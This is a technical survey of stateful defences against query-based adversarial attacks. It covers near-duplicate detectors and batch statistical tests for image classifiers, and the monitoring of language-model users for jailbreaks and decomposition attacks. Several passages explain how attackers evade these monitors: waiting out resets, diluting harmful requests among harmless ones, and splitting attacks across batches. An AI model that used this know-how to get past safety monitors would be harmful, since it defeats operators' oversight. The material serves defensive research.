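In the same experiments, the detector from 2019 flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of attack queries, and attackers who kept opening accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The detector clears its record after every detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 2.0%. Chen and colleagues had assumed that new accounts were not free, and the comparison mostly shows that cancelling accounts is a poor defence when they are.

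A shared record can cause false alarms, because one similar picture from any customer is enough for a flag. If two customers submit the same news photograph on the same day, the fingerprints match and Blacklight refuses the second one. Li and colleagues report that Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless pictures, but they measured this on standard test collections, the largest of which has 50,000 pictures. If a service stored a million pictures a day, each new picture would have at least 20 times as many chances of an accidental match.

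### Judging groups of queries

Adapted attacks published in 2023 defeated the leading designs of the time. In tests for *Query Provenance Analysis*, they succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar detector.

Li and colleagues designed Query Provenance Analysis in response. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, provided that the two are more alike than 90% of harmless pairs. An attack gradually builds up a large connected group, while most harmless pictures stay on their own. In one test, 84% of harmless pictures had no links at all. Each group gets a score,

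score = sum of the similarities of all links in the group.

The researchers chose the sum over the average because an adapted attack can make its queries less similar to one another but still needs many of them. The system then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest score is too many standard deviations above the mean to be plausible by chance. A neural network examines the shape of the groups this test flags and discards those that look harmless. The system evaluates only groups of more than 15 pictures.

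Many weak pieces of evidence can be convincing together, as with counting flags. In one adapted attack, no query was similar enough to an earlier one to cross the threshold for single pictures, but the group's score kept rising, and the system stopped the attack after 614 queries. The same attack evaded Blacklight after about 3,000 queries.

The researchers mixed attack queries with harmless pictures so that attacks made up 1% of the traffic. The table gives averages over six attacks and four image collections (three for PIHA, which requires colour pictures).

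| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Queries before first detection | Success of 2023 adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 5 | 78% |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5 | 88% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 96% | 0.04% | 20 | 4% |

The slower detection matters for very short attacks. Against Query Provenance Analysis, two of the adapted attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time on CIFAR-10, because on some pictures they needed fewer than ten queries, too few for any method that waits for a group of 15 to stop them.

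The neural network contributes a lot to the low false positive rate. Without it, the rate rose to 5.3% in a separate test with one attack. But the researchers trained the network on examples from the attack algorithms they later used in testing, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar attack is less certain.

Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who evaded Query Provenance Analysis by waiting for its daily reset would need 333 days. They divide the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20 queries that typically pass before detection. Attack lengths vary widely, however, and one of their attacks needs only 346 queries on ImageNet, which would take about 17 days by the same calculation.

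### Looking at how one query differs from the next

Park and colleagues look at the changes between pictures instead of the pictures themselves. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, their detector calculates the cosine of the angle between the changes x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. The cosine is 1 if the changes go in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they go in opposite directions.

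To see why attacks leave a pattern, suppose the attacker adds random noise to one picture x three times, sending x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The picture cancels out of the differences, which leaves u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. A picture has thousands of pixel values, and with that many values, separate samples of noise are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long. If each has length L, the two changes have a dot product of about −L² and lengths of about √2 × L, so the cosine is about

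−L² / (√2 L × √2 L) = −0.5.

Park and colleagues found that one common attack did produce many values near −0.5, along with values near 1 and −1. NES produced a spike at −0.71, the value the same algebra gives if the attacker adds and then subtracts each sample of noise. Harmless pictures gave widely scattered values. The detector collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a neural network classifies the histogram as an attack or as harmless.

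Because the original picture cancels out, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet. It recognized at least 99.4% of the attack sequences on both collections, including sequences from two attacks absent from its training data. The adapted attacks of 2023 succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The method has a different weakness because it depends on attack queries arriving one after another. With two harmless pictures for every attack query, detection fell to about 80%, and with ten it fell to almost zero. On a busy service, other customers' queries would dilute the attack in this way, so the basic method needs a separate stream for each account. Park and colleagues screened out pictures unlike any recent ones before the comparison. This brought detection back above 99% even with ten harmless pictures per attack query, but it makes the method depend on similarity between pictures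 again.

### A formula for the trade-off

Every detector that compares pictures needs a threshold for what counts as similar, and a looser threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how good this trade-off can be.

Their main theorem considers a detector that turns each picture x into a list of features H(x) and flags a picture whose features lie within a distance τ of an earlier one's. It assumes that distances between features roughly follow distances between pictures:

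K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

for two constants K_L and K_U. An attack query is an earlier picture plus random noise δ, which has standard deviation β in each of the picture's d pixel values. Let M be the average distance between two harmless pictures, f the chance that two harmless pictures match, and h the chance that an attack query matches the picture it came from. The argument has three steps.

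1. An attack query can match only if ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L, since otherwise its features are too far away.
2. Harmless pictures more than τ/K_U apart make up at least a share 1 − f of all pairs. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its average, so this share is at most M × K_U/τ. Therefore τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − f).
3. Putting the two together gives

h ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − f).

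Hooda and colleagues write this probability as γ(d/2, R²/2β²)/Γ(d/2), where γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. A lower false positive rate reduces the upper bound on detection by making R smaller. Noisier attack traffic also reduces this bound.

For the attacks in these experiments, however, the theorem's ceiling is close to 100%, because R is always at least M, the typical distance between unrelated pictures, and consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were at least 20 times closer together than that. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Blacklight, which can give two slightly different pictures the same fingerprint. K_L is then zero and the formula sets no limit.

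The accompanying experiments are stronger evidence that the trade-off is real. Hooda and colleagues took up to a million images from each of two collections and varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA. Catching more attack queries always meant more false matches, and the trade-off got worse as the attack queries spread further apart. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the noise exceeded 1% of the range of pixel values. The extra noise also makes the attacker's estimated direction less accurate.

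The false positive rate in the theorem is the chance that one pair of pictures matches by accident, but a service compares each new picture with every picture in its record. If the record holds a million pictures and matches are independent, the rate must be about one in a billion to keep a new picture's chance of any accidental match below 0.1%. A record shared among all customers therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a short record for each customer.

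### The two-phase detector of 2026

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, from June 2026, tries to avoid the trade-off by adding a second kind of evidence. The detector groups similar pictures, using a loose threshold that lets in many harmless ones. It then tracks the classifier's confidence in its original answer across each group, in the order the pictures arrived. During an attack, this confidence shifts gradually because every query depends on earlier answers. For stills from a fixed camera, it should go up and down without a trend. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values close together in time are correlated, and flags a group of at least 15 pictures if the p-value is below 0.025.

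In the main experiment, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 pictures from a standard collection and 2,000 video stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10: harmless queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries flagged | ImageNet: harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
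| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The main comparison, a false positive rate of at most 6% for the two-phase detector against 42% for Blacklight, uses Blacklight's recommended settings and the harder collection. The 6% is an average, and the rate reached 9% with one attack. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives but also almost half of its detections, so the two-phase detector is still clearly better at finding attacks.

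A false alarm rate of 6% is high when attacks are rare. In the experiment, it means about 420 flags on harmless pictures and 50 on attack queries, so 11% of flags are correct. If the same rate applied to whole sequences of queries, a service with 100,000 harmless sequences and 10 attacks a day would have 6,000 false alarms a day, or 600 for every attack. The service would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per sequence for half of its alarms to be genuine.

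The researchers tested whole sequences separately and got much better results. On each image collection, the two-phase detector flagged all of the attacks and none of 300 harmless sequences, while Blacklight with its recommended settings flagged 63% to 66% of the harmless ones. But zero false alarms in 300 sequences is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, by the usual 95% limit. At that rate, the imaginary service would have 1,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless sequences without a false alarm.

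The detector also withstood the adapted attacks of 2023, none of which succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence for the detector than it seems, because on CIFAR-10 the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight. In Li and colleagues' tests for Query Provenance Analysis, those attacks had beaten Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in 82% and 98% of attempts, and Park and colleagues also found Blacklight vulnerable on that dataset. The attacks in the 2026 tests may have been weaker. The tests also covered only the first phase, so they don't show how well the check on confidence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

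### Video frames and other harmless near-duplicates

Most of these experiments use a standard image collection, in random order, as the harmless traffic. Such collections contain few near-duplicates, and shuffling separates them. Two of the research teams also measured false positives on more realistic pictures. The last row of the table comes from the tests of Query Provenance Analysis, and the others come from Park and colleagues. A dash means there is no result.

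| Harmless pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | Changes between queries | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% | – |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% | – |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | – | 1.29% | – |
| Very similar frames from films | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% | – |
| Frames from YouTube videos of faces | 31.68% | 23.66% | – | 0.23% |

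Blacklight's false positive rate is more than 100 times higher on film and video frames than on shuffled photographs. The two teams used different footage and got similar results for both older detectors, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one dataset. Park and colleagues' method handles street scenes well but flags almost a fifth of very similar film frames. Query Provenance Analysis does far better on video. Its designers say this is because ordinary changes in angle and lighting split the frames into several scattered groups, whereas attack queries form one dense group.

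If a shop sent the service one frame a second from a security camera, then at the rates in the last row Blacklight would flag about 1,140 frames an hour and Query Provenance Analysis about eight. If the service only refuses to answer flagged queries, losing eight frames an hour may not matter. If it cancels the account at the first flag, the shop would probably lose its account within half an hour. The flags would come from the same few customers every day, which is an extreme case of the clustering that makes binomial false alarm rates too optimistic.

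Video is only one source of harmless repetition. Customers may resend a picture after a slow response, crop it and try again, or test their own software on the same image hundreds of times. A developer who checks how well a classifier copes with blurred or darkened pictures would produce traffic much like an attack. A service's number of false alarms depends on how common such customers are, which can't be learned from public image collections.

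The experiments also fix in advance the share of queries that belong to attacks. When that share is 1%, as in the tests of Query Provenance Analysis, and a detector flags 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of harmless ones, about 96% of the queries it flags belong to attacks. If only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, that figure would fall to about 19%, or to about 4% if the harmless traffic were all video. An operator could measure the false alarm rate by running a detector on live traffic for a few weeks without acting on its results, then checking a sample of the flagged accounts by hand.

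## Experiments on testing a batch of images as a whole

Detectors that look for near-duplicates miss an attacker who prepares adversarial examples offline and sends only the finished images, each based on a different photograph. A *two-sample test* can catch this attacker if enough of the images arrive close together. It compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones to check whether both could have come from the same source. Because the test never classifies single images, it also avoids the information loss from reducing scores to flags.

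### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most of these tests use a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It starts from a formula for the similarity of two images, usually

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / s²),

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The constant s controls how quickly it falls. In recent work, a and b are not raw pixels but lists of features, the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final answer. The discrepancy between reference images x and incoming images y is

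MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are two different reference images, and y and y′ two different incoming ones.

If both sets come from the same source, images from different sets are on average as similar as images from the same set. With an average similarity of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If an attack lowers the average similarity between the sets to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the result is 0.2. In a small batch, chance alone moves the result away from zero, so the operator needs a threshold.

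### Setting the threshold by shuffling

A *permutation test* finds the threshold from the images themselves. With 100 reference images, a batch of 50 and a false alarm rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the MMD between the reference set and the batch.
2. Mix all 150 images, deal them at random into groups of 100 and 50, and calculate the MMD between the groups.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 100 shuffled values.
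4. Sound the alarm if no more than four shuffled values are at least as large as the original.

In general, with R shuffles and a false alarm rate of α, the alarm sounds when

(1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the original) / (R + 1) ≤ α.

If the batch is clean, the original split is no different from a random one, so its value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 values. It lands in the top five with probability 5/101, or just under 5%. The argument works for any measure of difference, not only MMD. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test needs at least 999 shuffles. Calibrating a flag counter to that rate directly from recorded traffic took 999 clean windows, but this test uses shuffles instead of windows, so a small reference set is enough.

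Testing the batch as a whole requires a stronger assumption. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most α if the batch is clean and its images are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set. Shuffling destroys any clustering in harmless traffic, which recorded windows would preserve. Fifty harmless frames from one security camera look far more like one another than like a varied reference set, so they would probably set off the alarm. The limit also applies only to the average false alarm rate over possible reference sets. A service that keeps the same 100 images for months could have an unusual set that keeps its false alarm rate above α the whole time.

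The guarantee does not cover the chance of catching an attack. A test that ignored the images and sounded the alarm at random 5% of the time would also satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the power of their tests approaches 100% as both sets grow, if the attack changes what the test measures. This theorem does not give the power for a batch of 50.

The experiments below use a target false alarm rate of 5% per batch. At that rate, a service that received 5,000 images an hour and tested them in batches of 50 would have about 120 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, it would have two or three a day but would miss more attacks than the results below suggest.

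### The first experiments

The approach goes back to *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. Each batch contained only adversarial examples, and an attack counted as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. Fifty examples were enough for most combinations of attack and data. The test needed only 10 for some attacks, and 100 for one attack on a neural network that reads digits.

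Even with 500 examples, the test failed to detect an attack on a decision tree, a simpler kind of digit classifier. The attack changed about one pixel per image and left the MMD almost the same as for clean images.

Comparing inputs only with reference examples of the same class reduced some of the required batch sizes from 50 to 10. A service has to wait longer for ten inputs of one class than for ten of any class, which offsets part of the benefit.

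Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reveal malicious activity but can't identify which inputs an attacker has manipulated. To find individual inputs, they trained the classifier to recognize adversarial examples as an additional class. The classifier caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets. They note that later work defeated their approach with attacks that take more computation.

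Their measurements also show that harmless changes can raise the MMD more than an attack does. The MMD between ordinary training and test digits was 0.105, and the strongest attack they measured raised it to 0.603. Blurring the digits raised it to 1.021, and reducing their resolution raised it to 2.159, so images from a customer's bad scanner could look more suspicious than an attacker's images.

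### Small batches weaken the older test

By 2025 researchers had adapted MMD to the features of the classifier under attack, but the test still needed large batches. Zhou and colleagues found that the test's power on batches of only adversarial images fell from 91% with 100 images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit for a system that both detects attacks and tries to undo them. The system compares each batch with clean images and sends suspicious batches through a denoiser, a neural network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. The system's accuracy on clean images became stable only with batches of more than about 100 images.

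False alarms reduce accuracy only slightly in this design. The classifier got 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images right with the detector, and 85% when every image went through the denoiser. If 5% of clean batches were sent to the denoiser by mistake, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point. But the detector also misses some attacks, and those images skip the denoiser. Against an attacker who knew the whole system, accuracy was 68% with the detector and 72% with the denoiser alone.

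DDAD uses a fixed threshold, chosen on a separate set of images, instead of shuffling. On CIFAR-10, varying the threshold between 0.05 and 1 changed accuracy by up to 11 percentage points, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was 53.75% at a threshold of 0.025 and 0.46% at 0.030, presumably because the higher threshold let the attacked batches pass as clean. Accuracy on clean images was the same at both thresholds, so an operator who looked only at clean images would not notice that the defence had stopped working.

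### Measuring spread and instability

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD needs so many images because it is most sensitive to a shift in the average position of the features. Adversarial examples can leave the average nearly unchanged and still differ from clean images in other ways. MMD would also detect those differences with enough data, but chance variation hides them in a small batch. Their method, USAD, therefore measures two of the differences directly.

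*Variance discrepancy* compares how spread out the two sets are. With the similarity formula above, the spread of a set is

V = 1 − average similarity between two different images in the set,

and the statistic is (V of the reference set − V of the batch)². Adversarial examples tend to lie slightly outside the region that clean images occupy, which changes the spread. The test has to estimate only one number for each set, and a few images can be enough for that.

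*Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* compares how unstable the images are. The detector adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how the classifier's features change. It summarizes the changes in a covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the images. An attack usually pushes an image just across the boundary between two classes, where slight noise changes the features more than it does for a typical clean image.

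In a simulation with a simple two-dimensional classifier, each statistic responded only to its own kind of change. Spreading the points out raised the first and left the second at zero, while moving the points closer to the boundary did the reverse. USAD combines the two into one score,

T = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where v holds the two statistics and Σ describes how much they vary, and vary together, on clean images. The formula gives less weight to a noisy statistic and avoids counting the same evidence twice. Shuffling then sets the threshold for T.

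The table shows the power against a standard attack on CIFAR-10. The attack changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written 4/255). Every image in the batch is adversarial.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on classifier features | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| Best combination of several MMD tests | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Instability only | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
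| Spread only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

USAD clearly improves on the single MMD test at every batch size, but its advantage over the best combination of MMD tests is large only at ten images. Spread alone does just as well here, but it is easier to evade. When an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector tried to keep the statistic low, the power of the spread test with ten images fell from 100% to 19%, while USAD's fell to 82%. With 20 images, USAD's power was nearly 100%.

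Smaller changes are much harder to detect. At 1/255, with batches of 50, USAD's power ranged from 22% to 81% across five attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 14% to 75% on ImageNet. All of these images had fooled the classifier, so an attacker who can succeed with smaller changes is harder to catch. When the classifier was a vision transformer, a newer type, USAD detected all five attacks every time, even at 1/255. An adapted attack designed to keep its changes as small as possible reduced USAD's power to 45% with 50 images, though a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none of that attack's images.

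Adding more statistics does not always help. When Zhou and colleagues included MMD as a third component, power against one attack at 1/255 fell from 77% to 61%, because MMD added more noise than information.

### When only a few images are adversarial

Attackers rarely fill a whole batch. At 4/255, with batches of 50 images, USAD detected the attack 90% of the time when 20 images were adversarial, but only 35% of the time when 10 were. The spread test alone detected it 78% of the time with 10, so USAD, the combination that resists adapted attacks, performs worse here. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (Venkatesh and Steinbach, 2022) also found that small shares of adversarial images were hard to detect. Its two measures of how closely a batch overlaps with the training images moved noticeably once about a quarter of the batch was adversarial, but the paper did not develop them into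 a test with a known false alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues then tried lower attack shares and larger batches, using an attack with changes of up to 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images. The last column gives the highest power among four MMD-based tests.

| Attack share | USAD, 100 images | USAD, 500 images | USAD, 1,000 images | Best MMD-based test, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 93% | 96% | 58% |
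| 5% | 27% | 37% | 40% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| 1% | 9% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

A test that could not detect attacks would score about 5%. At an attack share of 1%, the test can therefore barely tell the larger batches from clean ones, even though a batch of 1,000 contains ten adversarial images. A batch of ten adversarial images alone would almost certainly be detected, even at half the perturbation.

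The flag counter in the running example, with its 1% false positive rate and 80% hit rate, does much better in theory. At the same 5% false alarm rate, it would detect an attack that contributes ten of 1,000 inputs about three quarters of the time. But USAD uses no attack examples, whereas the running example assumes a good per-input detector, which an operator may not have for an unfamiliar attack.

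Larger batches help so little in the table partly because the reference set stays the same size. For n reference images and m incoming ones, the effective sample size is

N = nm / (n + m).

With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues show that, once the attack is strong enough to stand out from chance variation, the probability of missing it is at most roughly

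exp(−C × N × π² × Δ²),

where π is the attack share, Δ measures how far purely adversarial images differ from clean ones, and C is a constant. Halving the attack share therefore requires four times the effective sample size, and going from 10% to 1% requires a hundred times.

By this rule, if 1% of the batch were adversarial, reaching the 84% power in the table would take roughly 10,000 reference images and a batch of 10,000. The batch would contain 100 adversarial images instead of ten. As with a flag counter, the number of attack images that get through grows with the square root of the window.

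### Harmless changes in the images

Zhou and colleagues measured how often harmless differences set off the alarm, using CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10. With 50 images per batch, the spread test flagged 9.8% of these clean batches and the instability test flagged 7.8%, compared with the intended 5%. They did not report the rate for the two tests combined.

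That is a modest increase for a collection whose makers tried to reproduce the original. USAD sounded the alarm about as often when real attacks made up 1% or 2% of a batch. An operator who saw the alarm rate rise from 5% to 9% could not tell whether the images came from a different collection or included a few attacks.

A higher threshold helps when the attack is strong. After setting the threshold so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it, Zhou and colleagues still detected more than 99% of batches full of adversarial images at 4/255. They propose testing whether the two sets are closer than some acceptable distance, rather than whether they are identical, but leave a formal test for later work. The operator would have to choose the acceptable distance from examples of harmless change, and any attack that stayed within it would go undetected.

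Larger batches make harmless shifts more of a problem. The theorem that power approaches 100% as the sets grow applies to any difference the statistics measure, whatever its cause. With 10,000 images in each set, a test could detect a trivial change, such as many users switching to a new phone camera, almost every time.

The same problem affects the choice of whose images to test together. Testing each customer separately gives the highest share of attack images in a batch, because an attacker's images don't mix with everyone else's. But a dental clinic's X-rays or a shop's product photographs would differ from a general reference set every day. Each customer would therefore need its own reference set, and the service would have to be sure that the set contained no attacks.

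A small video experiment shows that a closely matched reference set can work. Zhou and colleagues compared 40-frame clips from 65 attacked videos with clean clips of the same activity and detected 81.5% of the attacks with no false alarms. A real service would first have to work out which clean clips to compare each video with.

### Waiting for a batch to fill

A batch test can't run until the batch is full. At 5,000 images an hour, a batch of 50 fills in 36 seconds. A single customer who sends 1,000 images a day takes over an hour to fill a batch of 50, and a day to fill a batch of 1,000.

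DDAD can't answer until it has tested the batch, because the test result determines whether the images go through the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues suggest holding images in a queue until there are enough of them, and using smaller batches when traffic is slow. Smaller batches shorten the wait but make the detector less reliable. A service that uses the test only as an alarm can answer immediately and run the test afterwards, but by the time it detects an attack, the attacker already has the answers to every image in the batch.

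Fixed batches can also split an attack. Suppose an attacker sends 20 adversarial images in a row at 4/255, with half at the end of one batch of 50 and half at the start of the next. USAD has a 35% chance of detecting each half, which gives about a 58% chance of at least one alarm. If all 20 fell in the same batch, the chance would be 90%.

A sliding window, which tests the latest 50 images each time a new one arrives, would eventually contain all 20. It would also raise the alarm sooner, but repeated checking causes more false alarms unless the operator raises the threshold. It also takes more computing time. USAD needed 0.77 seconds to test a batch of 50 ImageNet pictures, so an hour's 5,000 tests would take 64 minutes. Zhou and colleagues say that calculating the comparisons among reference images in advance would at least halve the time. The operator could also test after every tenth image,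 which would need a tenth as many tests and delay an alarm by at most nine images.

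## Experiments on flagging users of language models from their request history

The best detectors for image classifiers look for near-duplicates, but the requests in a decomposition attack usually have little in common. For example, someone preparing to steal passwords might ask a language model for a login page, an email template and advice on web hosting, each of which is harmless on its own.

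Comparing requests by subject, a looser kind of similarity than wording, can help detect attacks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts and sends the most suspicious groups to a language model for review. The parts of one attack tend to share subtle features that come from its goal. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers a model would normally refuse to give, because testers reused variants of a jailbreak on different accounts. But harmless users also ask about the same subjects, so the monitor still needs a per-input detector to score each request.

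### How accurate current per-input detectors are

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors from 17 developers. Some are small models trained only to recognize harmful content or attacks, and others are general-purpose models used as judges. One test used 1,100 plainly harmful prompts and 300 plainly harmless ones. Another used prompts written as jailbreaks, where harmless requests still counted as harmless.

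| Detector | Type of prompt | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (specialized) | Plain | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | Plain | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard (specialized) | Jailbreak | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | Jailbreak | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | Jailbreak | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general-purpose) | Jailbreak | 77.7% | 14.4% |

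On plain prompts, the best detectors do better than the 80% hit rate and 1% false positive rate of the running example. However, the measured false positive rate of 0.0% comes from only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The test also leaves out borderline prompts, and the parts of a decomposition attack are borderline at most.

The false positive rates on jailbreak-like prompts would make it much harder to detect an attack by counting flags. Most customers don't send many harmless prompts in this form, but a company that tests AI systems might send almost nothing else. GPT-5.4, used as the detector, would flag about 125 of 1,000 such prompts, with a standard deviation of about 10. Ten attack inputs would add only seven flags, or 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 in the running example.

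Newer or larger general-purpose models rarely caught more jailbreaks than their predecessors, but most flagged fewer harmless prompts, which is a valuable improvement for a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many jailbreaks as Sonnet 4.5 (78% against 77%) but flagged 14% of harmless prompts instead of 26%. Each attack input therefore adds about 50% more to the count with Sonnet 4.6, measured in standard deviations of a clean count. GPT-5.4 would also be slightly better for counting than GPT-5.2, even though it misses more jailbreaks.

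A system that counts suspicious inputs has to run its detector on every input, so cost matters too. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, checking a million model answers would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 and $11 with Qwen3Guard run in batches. Both caught more than 95% of plainly harmful answers and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones.

### Single requests from a decomposition attack

Detectors do far worse on the parts of a decomposition attack. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) created questions about biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse to answer, and broke them into smaller questions. They also broke up questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, which the same models almost always answer. The detector had to distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of answered ones.

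The experiments measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Llama Guard 3, a specialized detector with 8 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposition attacks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the harmful and harmless examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. A real service would probably see less improvement, because the training examples came from the same attack method as the test examples.

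How well counting works depends on the detector's hit rate at a low false positive rate, which AUC alone does not determine. If the scores of attack requests and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a hit rate of about 2.5% at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to about 9%. With the trained detector, it would take almost a hundred attack requests to raise the flag count as much as ten do in the running example.

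### Keeping a record of the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tried to identify attackers from their request histories. The simplest method gives a language model a rolling window of the user's most recent requests and asks whether the user is harmful. The researchers assumed the window would hold about 30 requests, because the model can read only a limited amount of text. The method worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones.

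The alternative keeps a record of up to 30 of each user's requests, chosen because the trained Llama Guard scored them as most harmful, however long ago the user sent them. When a new request arrives, a language model processes the record, ordered from most to least harmful, and classifies the user as harmful or not. If the user is classified as harmful, the service refuses all their further requests.

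The researchers tested the record on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the record raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, it raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model is better at reasoning about a list of examples in its prompt, which probably explains the difference. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might gain more from the record.

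Even an AUC of 0.86 is too low for suspending users automatically. By the same bell-curve calculation, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless users would flag about 21% of attackers. On a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would flag about 21 attackers and 10,000 harmless users.

The model also re-evaluates the user after every new request, so the threshold has to allow for repeated checks, as in the sequential tests described earlier. A fixed standard would be biased against the heaviest users, because the 30 most suspicious of 4,000 harmless requests will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

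### How harmless requests dilute the evidence

An attacker can hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. The table shows how this affects the rolling window and the record when an attacker scatters four harmful requests at random through the history. It assumes bell-shaped scores and a detector with an AUC of 0.76 on single requests.

| Requests in the history | Harmful requests among the latest 30, on average | Harmful requests among the 30 most suspicious, on average |
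|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Extra harmless requests push harmful ones out of the rolling window regardless of score, but push them out of the record only by scoring higher. A detector with an AUC of 0.76 gives many harmless requests high scores, so they eventually fill the record too. The attacker's record then looks like any other user's, and catching the attacker means lowering the threshold and falsely flagging more users. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls with either method.

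Brown and colleagues also measured precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks. When they judged requests one at a time, precision fell from 16% with one harmful request in ten to almost zero with one in 4,000. With the record, it stayed between 13% and 19%, which means four to seven false alarms for each correct one. (The paper lists false positive rates beside these figures, but they are simply one minus the precision. They measure the share of alarms that are false, not the share of harmless users who set off an alarm.)

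This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the record. The first set of figures appears to count requests and the second to count users, and attackers can be much more common among the test users than harmful requests are among all requests. The stable precision at the lowest attack share is also questionable. If histories contained at most 400 requests, an attacker who made one harmful request in every 4,000 would usually have none in the history. The precision at that point may reflect the mix of users in the test more than an ability to recognize attackers.

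### Tracking what a user has obtained

*Magnet* records what the model's answers have given the user, rather than how suspicious the requests looked. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model checks which of these components the answers provided and adds any new ones to the user's inventory. *Magnet* flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

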